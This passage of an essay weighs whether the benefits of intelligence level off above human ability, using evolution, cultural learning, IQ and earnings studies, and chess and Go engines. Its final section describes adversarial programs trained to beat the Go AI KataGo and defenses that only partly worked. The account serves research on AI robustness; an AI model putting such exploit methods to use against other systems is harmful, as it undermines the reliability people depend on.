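| AD 1 | 230 million | 230 | 4.8 | 29 times |
| Today | 8.2 billion | 8,200 | 8.0 | 260 times |

Human brains did not gain neurons over those 12,000 years, so additional neurons cannot explain the rise from 2.4 to 260. A curve that rises sharply just before human level and stays flat beyond it would pass through the same two points.

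Yudkowsky also thinks brain size is weak evidence here. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if apes had only needed bigger brains, humans would have evolved much faster. He attributes most of the difference to how the brain works. He finds the intermediate stages more informative. If a mutation let a brain do its usual work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and extra thinking were nearly worthless, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Over most of hominin history brains grew instead, so better thinking must still have led to more surviving children.

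This is a good reason to believe that returns did not collapse anywhere between ape and human. It is not evidence about returns above the human level, and Yudkowsky allows that returns measured in offspring, or the returns on a larger brain, may have leveled off recently.

### Culture as a rival explanation

The growth in the table came largely from what people had learned from one another, and many critics think the same is true of the whole difference between us and chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls this difference "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Unlike humans, other apes have no symbolic language and build up almost no knowledge from one generation to the next. A species can start doing these things only once. On this view, machines could be cleverer than people without differing from us in the way we differ from chimpanzees.

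The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), and much of his evidence comes from people who lacked knowledge that others had. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They tried to live on flour from a local fern called nardoo, but skipped the steps the Yandruwandha used to remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both died. Their companion John King moved in with the Yandruwandha and survived. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of northwestern Greenland and killed many of the people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. Although the survivors had ordinary human brains and strong reasons to reinvent the kayak, they went without both for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and showed them how to make them.

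Henrich also has a simple model of two imaginary peoples, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. A Genius works out a certain invention once in 10 lifetimes, and a Butterfly once in 1,000. Each Genius has one friend to learn from and each Butterfly has ten, and a person has a 50% chance of learning the invention from each friend who has it. If p is the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention, then p = 0.1 + 0.9 × p/2, which gives 18%. Although the Butterflies are a hundred times less inventive, the same reasoning gives 99.9% for them.

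In a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion in AI, Chollet wrote that most of our intelligence is outside our brains, in our civilization, and that a single brain could not design something smarter than itself. If so, a somewhat better brain in the same civilization might not achieve much more than the brains already there.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the same long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following a person's gaze. On the physical tests the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests the children averaged 74%,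 the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Chimpanzees did far better than the children at using the stick and far worse at copying a solution.

The result fits Henrich's account well, but the children were toddlers and many of the apes were adolescents or adults. Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) later compared children and apes through early childhood. Two-year-olds and apes of the same age did about equally well on physical tasks. By age four, the children were ahead on physical tasks too, where the apes had barely improved, and the children's lead on social tasks had grown. So people also become better than apes at solving problems individually, though some of that improvement may come from talking with adults.

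Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups could build on earlier discoveries. Their puzzle box had three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees did not do.

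The difference between chimpanzees and humans is not quite all or nothing, however, because chimpanzees can evidently learn by example a skill they fail to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) left a box that dispensed peanuts with 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary for three months, and none of them worked out how to use it. After the researchers trained two chimpanzees to use it, 14 others learned the skill. Nobody has yet seen chimpanzees accumulate such skills over many generations.

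### What culture itself required

We still need to explain why chimpanzees don't accumulate knowledge. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and after years of speech training she could say about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the reason, but later chimpanzees who learned hand signs did not go on to use them as children use language. These chimpanzees were surrounded by human culture but absorbed little of it, so something in their minds must have held them back. If a change in the brain made culture possible, then the benefits of culture count as returns to that change, even if most of them took tens of thousands of years to arrive.

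The disagreement is then about whether any change of that kind is still to come. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, begins to question the comparison with chimpanzees, on which much of Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet depends. In his longer 2013 paper, Yudkowsky takes the objection more seriously. He grants that learning to pass on knowledge may have been a one-time gain, but thinks people may be only 1% of the way past that threshold, because we talk slowly and misunderstand one another, and every child starts from nothing. He also raises a reply critics could make, that going from no sharing to 1% might matter more than going from 1% to 99%. Against that, he mentions the printing press, which only improved sharing but preceded an enormous acceleration. Much else changed in Europe in those centuries, so the example shows that better sharing still helped, but not how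 much.

Henrich's model supports a similar conclusion if one considers when an invention first appears as well as how widely it spreads. Good connections keep an invention alive once somebody has it, but how soon somebody does depends on inventiveness. If an invention were a thousand times harder, a Genius would work it out once in 10,000 lifetimes and a Butterfly once in a million. A band of 1,000 Geniuses would then wait about 10 generations for it, and a band of 1,000 Butterflies about 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years.

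In the model, a population can be both inventive and well connected. If each Genius has ten friends, 99.9% of them end up with the original invention too. Machines can read what people have written, so they could start from our culture instead of building one from scratch, as our ancestors did. One system can also pass what it has learned to another far more fully than a teacher can. Vinding may well be right that nobody can repeat the step from no culture to some, but culture multiplies what its members can do, so abler members would gain more from it.

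### Whether a limit at human level would be a coincidence

The threshold argument alone gives no reason to think that the maximum is far above the minimum. Chalmers offers one: it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to arrive at an upper bound. A rough calculation suggests how surprising. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a human has 86 billion, a difference of about 8.5 orders of magnitude. Most healthy adult human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. If a limit were equally likely to fall anywhere on this logarithmic scale, the chance that it fell within the human range would be under 4%, and allowing for limits above the human level would make that chance smaller.

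The figure depends on an arbitrary scale and on the assumption that the position of the limit is unrelated to what made us human. If the two are related, the match could be unsurprising.

James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that once a species has shared ideas and large societies, natural selection no longer favors cleverness. Any intelligent aliens would then also have an average IQ of about 100, because the change that starts a civilization also stops ability from rising. The timing is doubtful. Our ancestors made stone tools and passed on the skill for some three million years, and their brains roughly tripled in size over that time, perhaps because culture favored the fastest learners. If Miles is right, his argument explains why evolved minds would stop near the minimum for civilization, which is the third step of the threshold argument. He says this is as far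 as minds can get naturally, but engineers don't have to wait for natural selection.

The other possible connection is that thinking ability has a final threshold and humans have crossed it. A chimpanzee cannot understand the number thirty-seven, but perhaps a mind that can handle language and abstract symbols can eventually understand anything. *are human brains universal*, a forum post, considers the possibility that, although chimpanzees will never solve most problems in mathematics or physics, a superintelligence would solve only the problems that human civilization could solve anyway, just faster. The human level would then be special because the same ability that made civilization possible would also let people grasp anything a mind can grasp.

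The theoretical support for this comes from computing, where any machine that can carry out a few basic operations can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that this proves too much, since it would also apply to an immortal mouse. A person who cannot learn linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The person would still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

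Even if humans have passed the last threshold, so that we could eventually solve any problem a better mind could, some solutions might take us centuries. A vaccine designed after an epidemic comes too late for its victims, and a general can't use a maneuver he finds a year after the battle. A mind above human level could still be much better than ours at solving the same problems quickly, reliably and with fewer resources.

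## Differences among people: whether the ablest keep gaining

If extra intelligence helps people accomplish little more beyond about human level, the slowdown may already be visible among people. Someone cleverer than 999 people in 1,000 would then accomplish little more than someone cleverer than 95 in 100. We can check this because researchers have compared the test scores of hundreds of thousands of young people with what they went on to do.

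An IQ test ranks people against others of their own age and fits the ranks to a bell-shaped curve with an average of 100. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points. About 16% of people score above 115 (one standard deviation above average), 2.3% above 130 (two) and 0.13%, or about 1 in 740, above 145 (three). The top 1% starts at about 135 and runs up to the most able person alive, so it covers about a third of the whole range.

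### Inside the top 1%

Ordinary school tests can't tell the ablest students apart, because these students all get nearly every question right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, avoided this problem by giving twelve-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam that Americans usually take at about seventeen. Researchers have been following more than 5,000 of the high scorers since.

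*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) looked at 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics by age 13. More than 25 years later, the higher scorers among them were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Because high scores also help people get into graduate school, the researchers compared people only with others who had the same level of degree, and found the same pattern among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates.

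The ablest participants, about 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, were 38 when researchers last counted their achievements. Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that 44% of them held a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law, and that together they had published 392 refereed papers in science and technology. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a replication with 259 equally high scorers from a separate talent search at Duke University. By age 40, 37% had a doctorate, 7.5% had tenure as professors and 9% had a patent.

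The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was one of the children in the original study, quotes results for its earlier and less selective groups on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2015). Four decades later, 4.1% of the people in those groups had tenure at a major research university. This is lower than the Duke figure of 7.5%, but that figure may include tenure at less prestigious colleges, so the comparison within degree levels is better evidence.

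These studies can't rule out that the highest scorers were also the most interested in science or worked the hardest at it. A count of patents also doesn't measure how valuable each one was. Still, if ability had stopped mattering at an IQ of 135, differences above that point shouldn't have predicted anything.

### Looking for a threshold in the whole population

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, found no point at which higher intelligence scores stopped helping, contrary to the common belief that the benefit ends, or even reverses, above an IQ of about 120. They studied 48,558 people in four representative groups from the United States and Britain. For each of many outcomes in work, education, health and social life, they compared how well a straight line and a curve fit the relationship with intelligence. The straight line accounted for between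 0.2% and 26% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome, and the curve accounted for an average of only 0.1% more.

A sample of that size should include about 4,400 people with an IQ above 120, so the result is strong evidence against a threshold there. It should include only about 65 people above 145, too few to settle much about the very top. The study of precocious children covers that range better, though for fewer outcomes.

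A similar idea, that creativity stops rising with intelligence above some threshold, goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little support for it. Several of the studies that report a threshold were small, and they place it at different levels. Larger studies mostly find none, and Guilford couldn't find one either. But the relationship can be weak even without a threshold. Wai and Brown cite a pooled analysis in which the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement was only 0.16, so ability accounted for less than 3% of the differences in achievement. The analysis left out gifted samples and relied mostly on self-reported achievements, both of which probably weakened the correlation.

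### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

The best evidence of flattening comes from Swedish wage data. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the wages of about 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2–3% (Linköping University, 2023). In a University of Amsterdam statement (2023), the researchers attributed this largely to luck and social background.

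The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) quotes the paper's methods, which show two limits. The top 1% is only about 590 men, though that is enough to estimate an average fairly well. The test also scores ability from 1 to 9. On a standard scale of this kind, the highest score covers about the top 4%, so men of quite different ability could all score 9.

A more serious problem is that the study measures how clever the highest earners are, but the return to intelligence depends on how much the cleverest people earn. Suppose 100 men in 10,000 are brilliant, and each has a 10% chance of reaching the top pay bracket, while the others each have a 1% chance. The bracket will then contain 10 brilliant men and 99 others, so more than nine in ten top earners won't be brilliant, even though brilliance makes a man ten times as likely to become one.

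Luck can even explain the slight dip at the top. The blog Oikofuge connects the Swedish result with a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012), in which early successes make later ones more likely. Highly skilled people are rare, and a lucky start adds little to their record because they succeed often without it. Moderately skilled people are common enough that the luckiest of them can outnumber the highly skilled at the very top. Average skill is then lower among the most successful than among those just behind them, even though more skill always improves a person's chances.

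Swedish data grouped by test score show no plateau in earnings at high ability. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes an analysis of conscripts in which earnings rose most steeply with ability in the lowest-scoring group and more slowly, at similar rates, in all the others.

The Swedish plateau is also absent in Finland and Norway. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. Men in the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. In both countries, the relationship between scores and earnings was steepest at the top.

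Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, had already looked for the plateau in Finnish data. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish graphs look almost identical. In the top tenth, the Finnish curve keeps rising, and 29% of the top 1% of earners have the highest grade. Both countries' data use the same nine-point scale, so the scale alone can't explain the difference. Terviö suggests that the two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test, but calls the discrepancy a mystery.

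Pay is a poor measure of achievement. Böhm, in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, found that wages in finance rose extraordinarily over several decades while the talent of Swedish finance workers did not improve, either on average or at the top. Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, argues that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through education. If so, part of the apparent return to thinking better is a return to holding a degree. The results for patents and papers are harder to explain this way, because they hold among people with the same level of degree. Terviö also cites research on Finnish inventors that found the same steep pattern. About 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

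### The argument from leaders

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that machines may come to process information far better than people, but doubt that this would make them much better at running companies or countries. Long-term strategy depends on many people whose reactions are hard to predict, so they expect clever planning to bring diminishing returns there much sooner than in engineering. They cite the intelligence scores of Swedish men. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earn three times as much. If information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They concede that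 companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but think it unlikely that firms paying so much would all make the same mistake.

The top 0.1% is a much stricter standard than it looks. Suppose returns never diminish, in the sense that each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies a man's chance of getting a certain job by the same factor, e^m. Ability in the population follows a bell curve proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations above average. Multiplying that curve by e^(mz) gives another bell curve of the same width, centered on m, so men in the job will average m standard deviations above the population mean.

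| Job | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Factor per extra standard deviation | Chance of a man at +3, compared with an average man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 times |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6 times |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 2.0 | 8 times |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 2.3 | 13 times |
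| Doctor | 1.2 | 3.3 | 37 times |
| Imaginary leader from the top 0.1% | 3 | 20 | 8,100 times |

On these assumptions, the ablest men are 13 times as likely as average men to run a large company, and the advantage never levels off. Yet the typical chief executive is only moderately clever. For the average chief executive to be three standard deviations above the population mean, a man at that level would have to be about 8,100 times as likely as an average man to get the job. So a modest average among chief executives doesn't show that returns have flattened. The figures do support the milder part of Barak and Edelman's case, that ability counts for less in choosing leaders than in choosing doctors. But chief executives of larger companies have higher average ability, which counts somewhat against the view that extra ability doesn't help with bigger and more complicated decisions.

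Boards and voters also look for other things, such as nerve, charm, experience and family connections. Someone very good in several respects will usually beat someone extraordinary in one. In the Finnish data, scores on a personality test that covered self-confidence and leadership motivation rose with pay much as cognitive scores did, and the two kinds of score had a correlation of only 0.41. Many of the cleverest people probably also prefer research to management.

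American leaders may be further above average in ability than Swedish ones. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018), in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability*, estimate that about half of the leaders they studied were in the top 1% of ability. The share ranged from about 21% of House members to 90% of academics at the Davos meetings. However, they inferred each person's ability from the average test scores at their university. Elite universities also give students contacts and prestige, and they admit some students for reasons other than test scores, so these estimates are probably too high.

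All of this evidence is about who becomes chief executive, and it doesn't measure how much better a company does under a cleverer one. If boards don't favor cleverer candidates, that could be because they have found cleverness to be of no use in the job or because they choose badly, and the hiring record would look the same in either case.

### How far human genes could go

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that the most intelligent people alive are far below the highest intelligence that human biology allows. Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence by a tiny amount, and everyone inherits a mix of helpful and unhelpful ones. Even a genius has only somewhat more of the helpful ones than other people.

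Coin tosses give a simplified version of the calculation. With 10,000 fair coins, the average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. A result of 5,150 heads is three standard deviations above average, a level that about 1 person in 740 reaches. All heads would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. Nobody has ever been born with anything close to the genetic equivalent, because the odds against it are astronomical. Hsu expects that editing or selecting genes could one day produce people far outside the present range, and puts the theoretical maximum at an IQ above 1,000.

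The calculation assumes additivity, meaning that each variant has the same effect whatever the other variants are. There is decent evidence for this within the normal range. Okbay and colleagues (2022) searched the genomes of about three million people for variants linked to years of schooling. They also checked whether two copies of a variant had more or less than twice the effect of one, and found no clear examples. Breeders have also pushed other traits well beyond their original range by accumulating small effects. For example, researchers at the University of Illinois have selected maize for oil since 1896 and raised the kernels' oil content from about 5% to about 20%.

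Although the effects of genetic variants add up among ordinary people, they may not at 100 standard deviations, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Given the wiring trade-offs that Hofman described, a variant that thickens nerve fibers and a variant that adds neurons might each help an average person but interfere with each other in someone who has thousands of each kind. Some variants that raise test scores may also harm health, and a person with all of them might not survive.

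The result also depends on how common the helpful versions are. If most of the variation comes from mildly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed, the typical person already has the better version of most genes. With coins that land heads 90% of the time, the average is 9,000 heads, the standard deviation is 30, and all heads is only 33 standard deviations above average. At 99%, all heads is 10 standard deviations above average, which would still be far beyond anyone who has ever lived but well short of 100.

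An IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning either. IQ scores come from ranking people, and nobody is at that level. The number is based on a count of helpful variants, and nobody knows how well someone with that many would think. Barak and Edelman could accept that such people are possible and still doubt that they would be much better leaders.

### Beyond the range of the data

Luck can hide an important return to ability among people, because they differ so little in ability compared with the differences machines might reach. Suppose a company's yearly result equals its leader's planning ability plus luck, and that luck varies five times as much as ability among leaders. Ability then explains only about 4% of the differences in results. A leader one standard deviation abler than a rival does better in 56% of years, which hardly anyone would notice. A leader 20 standard deviations abler does better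 in 99.8% of years. That last figure assumes that results keep rising at the same rate over all 20 standard deviations, which we can't test with data on human leaders.

The same caution applies to the rising curves. They show that returns in science haven't run out by the top 1 in 10,000, so a ceiling below that level is unlikely, but the curves could still start to flatten just above it. People also compete for many of the outcomes measured. Universities have a limited number of tenured posts, and only the first inventor to file gets the patent. If everyone became abler by the same amount, the number of posts would stay the same. The figures therefore partly measure the advantage of being cleverer than one's rivals, which may be larger or smaller than the benefit to the world of having more intelligence in it. That advantage would matter for a machine competing with people, but not for a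 patient waiting for a new drug, who only needs somebody to find it.

Every person in these studies also has a human working memory, thinks at roughly human speed and needs years to learn a profession, so comparing them provides little evidence about what would happen if those limits changed. Board games offer a more direct test, since chess programs took decades to go from beginner to world champion level and then kept improving.

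## Chess and Go: how far machines went past the best players

Chess has the best record of how far performance can go beyond human level, because players have had numerical ratings for decades. These ratings use the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If a player's rating is d points higher than an opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

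Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. For a lead of 700 points, 10^(−700/400) is about 0.018, so the expected score is 1/1.018, or about 98%. A player with that lead might win 96 of 100 games and draw the other four.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. Ratings can therefore be compared only within a pool of players who play one another, and the best people and the best programs now rarely play each other in rated games. Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 rating list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804, followed by Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, both with 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината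 на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026).

Chess programs, or engines, have their own rating lists, which disagree. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rates the free engine Stockfish 18 at 3612. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same engine at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for games that begin with the pieces shuffled. Pohl (2026) fixes the newer Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines no longer have realistic human ratings. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from these figures gives leads of 800 to 1,300 points, but none is a meaningful measure of how far ahead engines are.

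The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list is a better guide, because its testers set the scale around 1990 using games between programs and human tournament players. The top engine in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) is rated 3610, which is 728 points above Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has reached. By the formula, the engine would score about 98.5% against Carlsen at his best. The scale may have drifted since 1990, but it would have to be wrong by hundreds of points for the engine and Carlsen to be close in strength.

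### Before and after human level

The research group AI Impacts estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion level, from 1957 to 2006. The figures below combine AI Impacts' data with the 2023 Swedish list and a 1984 rating from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

| Year | Best rating among programs | Average gain per year since the previous row |
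|---|---|---|
| 1957 | About 800, a human beginner's level | – |
| 1984 | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | 2902, above any human rating | 58 |
| 2020 | 3558 | 47 |
| 2023 | 3610 | 17 |

The first figure is uncertain, because AI Impacts took it from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find Moravec's source. The last is based on only 297 games. Some of the gains also came from faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of engines' recent progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

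Chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year on their way through the human range and 47 a year in the 14 years after they left it. Their progress slowed much later, at around 3,500 points. This suggests that the best players were not close to the limit of what is possible in chess. If they had been, progress should have slowed as programs approached 2,800.

Progress in other games also took decades. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says checkers programs took about forty years to get from respectable amateur to world class. Yudkowsky had argued that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person, so machines might cross it almost overnight. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein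 Meets The Rising Mouse* describes finding this argument convincing until Katja Grace of AI Impacts produced the data on games.

Go fits both views to some extent. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old, and in September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional on equal terms. Six months later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. But the time programs took to cross the human range mostly measures how hard it was to build better ones, not how valuable better play was or how far play could improve beyond the best people.

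### Signs of a ceiling

Top engines now seldom beat one another from balanced openings. In CCRL's (2026) blitz (fast chess) list, computed from almost two million games, engines rated near 2500 draw 20–30% of their games, while the best draw about 75–90%. Stockfish 17.1 drew 74.8% of its 3,086 games and scored 62.2% overall, so it must have lost about 0.4%, or roughly a dozen games. Banks (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, explains that the top engines search so deeply that they have difficulty beating each other, which compresses their ratings.

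Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, but most experts think it is. If they are right, a perfect player would never lose, and could beat an engine only when the engine made a mistake. Suppose the engine loses a fraction q of its games against this player and draws the rest. The perfect player scores (1 + q)/2, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 400 × log₁₀((1 + q)/(1 − q)) points. If the engine loses one game in ten, it is only 35 points below the perfect player. Even if it loses half of them, it is 191 points below, which is less than the gap between Carlsen and a grandmaster rated 2600. So if chess is a draw, there is an upper bound on performance in matches that begin from the normal position, and engines may be fairly near it, although AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no particular upper bound on chess performance.

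The evidence from new versions is less clear. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, which introduced a neural network in 2020, gained about 130 Elo points over its predecessor. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points and Stockfish 19 up to 44. These smaller gains may not mean that progress is slowing, because version 11 had gained only 50 points and version 12 may have been an unusually large jump. Version 19 also wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against version 18. In each pair, the engines play the same opening twice and switch sides.

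Extra computing adds fewer rating points than it used to. A contributor to *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, a TalkChess forum discussion, notes that the gain from extra thinking time shrinks as games get longer, but that this effect disappears if one counts only wins and losses. As with the logistic curve earlier, whether returns diminish depends on the measure. A longer search still finds better moves, but they change the result less often when the opponent was going to draw anyway.

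A person with a computer is already close to this ceiling. Correspondence chess players have days for each move and are allowed to use engines. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) reports that the vast majority of their games end in draws, as do games between engines. So the best player alone has a great deal of room to improve, while a competent player with an engine has very little.

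### What better play can make up for

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, show how large a disadvantage a better player can overcome, which a 98% score in games with equal material doesn't. A knight is traditionally worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, and a grandmaster who loses a knight for nothing against another grandmaster will normally resign.

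Most of the recent games involve Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that learned by playing against itself. Its developers have built versions for playing at a disadvantage, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) covers the games below against David Navara and Awonder Liang, and VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* covers the Benjamin match. The Nakamura results come from Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The other results come from two later Leela Chess Zero reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In a 3+2 game, the human has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

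| Leela plays without | Human opponent | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3+2 | 44½–14½ |
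| A rook | Players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| A queen, against a human without one knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3+1 | 14–20 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet, faster than blitz | Drawn match |

Xiong won a $300 prize for being the first strong player to finish ahead with a queen against a knight. No other grandmaster who tried succeeded, and the runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, because it blocks the position and the human has to find a way through.

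A perfect player with an extra rook would beat Leela however well it played. Leela can recover only because people make mistakes, so odds games measure how far people fall short of perfect play. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook won a game with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%.

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, yet one beat Leela easily and the other lost badly. The main change between the two matches was that the developers replaced Leela's ordinary network with one trained specifically for odds games. Leela's score rose from 30% to 68%, a gain of about 280 points by the Elo formula, although 24 games are too few for a precise figure. Before the change, an engine far above any human at ordinary chess was still poor at the closely related task of making trouble for a fallible opponent from a losing position. Kaufman expects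 the odds versions to keep improving much faster than engines can at standard chess, so there may be plenty of room for improvement in odds games even if there is little in games between engines that start level.

More thinking time helps people a great deal. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the long Jerusalem games, a difference of almost 600 points. That figure is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different, but Benjamin's match also suggests that time helps. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2473, far below Nakamura, won a match with an hour per game at the same odds at which Nakamura had lost 14–2 in blitz. Benjamin won the first two games by steering for closed positions with symmetrical pawns, an old weakness of engines.

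Kaufman estimates that in long games Leela would be level with a 2600 player if it started without a knight, and with a 2400 player if it started without a rook. By that estimate, Carlsen should score about 76% against Leela with an extra knight and 91% with an extra rook. The Leela bots play almost instantly in these games, so they might do better if they took as long as their opponents. Much of an engine's advantage is speed. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be level with the world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds for every two hours.

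### Handicap stones, and a weakness nobody expected

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player can begin with extra stones. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four extra stones against a perfect player. Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in an online game in January 2018 and won in 77 moves.

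Lee Sedol played his retirement match against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019, with two hours per player plus overtime. He won the first game, with a two-stone handicap, after HanDol misread a fight. He then lost the second game on equal terms and the third with two stones. HanDol's developers had given it little practice at handicap games, and Leela was likewise using an ordinary network when it lost to Navara. A few games can't measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that the best programs were already about two stones stronger than the best people. The old guess about perfect play would allow that gap to grow slightly.

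In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They had trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned its approach and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help during play.

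KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. A single rating can't represent this circle, and the Elo formula assumes that such circles don't occur. A rating of 3600 or 4000 therefore shows how well an engine does against the usual opponents, but it may not predict how the engine will do against an unusual one.

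KataGo's developers added positions of the troublesome kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that remedy, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers won roughly eight or nine games in ten against each of the three, usually by exploiting the same general kind of mistake. The repair was therefore partial at best in 2024, even in a game where testing is easy and the developers knew what was wrong.

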